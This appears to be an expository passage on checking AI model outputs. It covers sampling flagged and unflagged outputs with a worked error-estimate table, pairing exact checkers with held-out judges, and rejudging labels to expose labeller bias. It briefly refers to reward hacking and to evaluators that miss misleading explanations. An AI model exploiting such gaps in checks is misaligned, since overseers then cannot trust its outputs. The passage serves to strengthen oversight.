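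Developers can combine random checks with uncertainty by checking uncertain outputs more often while giving every output some chance of selection. Suppose an estimate flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people check 250 flagged outputs and 250 others:

| Outputs | Checked | Errors found | Outputs represented by each check | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged | 250 | 50 | 4 | 200 |
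| 9,000 others | 250 | 5 | 36 | 180 |

The flagged outputs have ten times the error rate of unflagged outputs, so the uncertainty estimate is informative. Yet almost half of all errors are in outputs it did not flag, though this figure is rough because it is based on only five cases. A developer who checked only flagged outputs would not discover this.

Exact checkers, such as a test for a program or the known answer to a math problem, make these checks easy to run. They also avoid biases that learned judges share, which is why *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* recommends pairing an exact checker with a held-out judge when measuring shared error. Even occasional checks can help, as they did when Rentschler and Roberts showed a judge a few true answers. But a checker can miss problems it doesn't test for, such as a misleading explanation that comes with a correct final answer.

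For open-ended requests, the most direct remedy is to collect human labels on the policy's own outputs. Xu and colleagues suggest asking people to judge the most uncertain responses and adding those judgments to the training data, but they did not test this. A single well-chosen judgment can be enough. Brown and colleagues needed only one extra recording of idle play in their Seaquest experiment.

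New labels of this kind can resolve (a) and (b) because they supply the missing comparisons. They also help with (c) when the model class is at fault, since a mismatch that persists after retraining suggests that the class cannot represent the labellers' preferences. They do not expose biased labels if the same hurried people judge the new outputs. To detect that bias, a developer could have experts with more time rejudge a random subset. Suppose hurried labellers prefer a worthless feature 62% of the time and careful ones are indifferent. In 300 careful judgments, the feature would be preferred about 50% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 points, which is enough to show that the original labels were biased.
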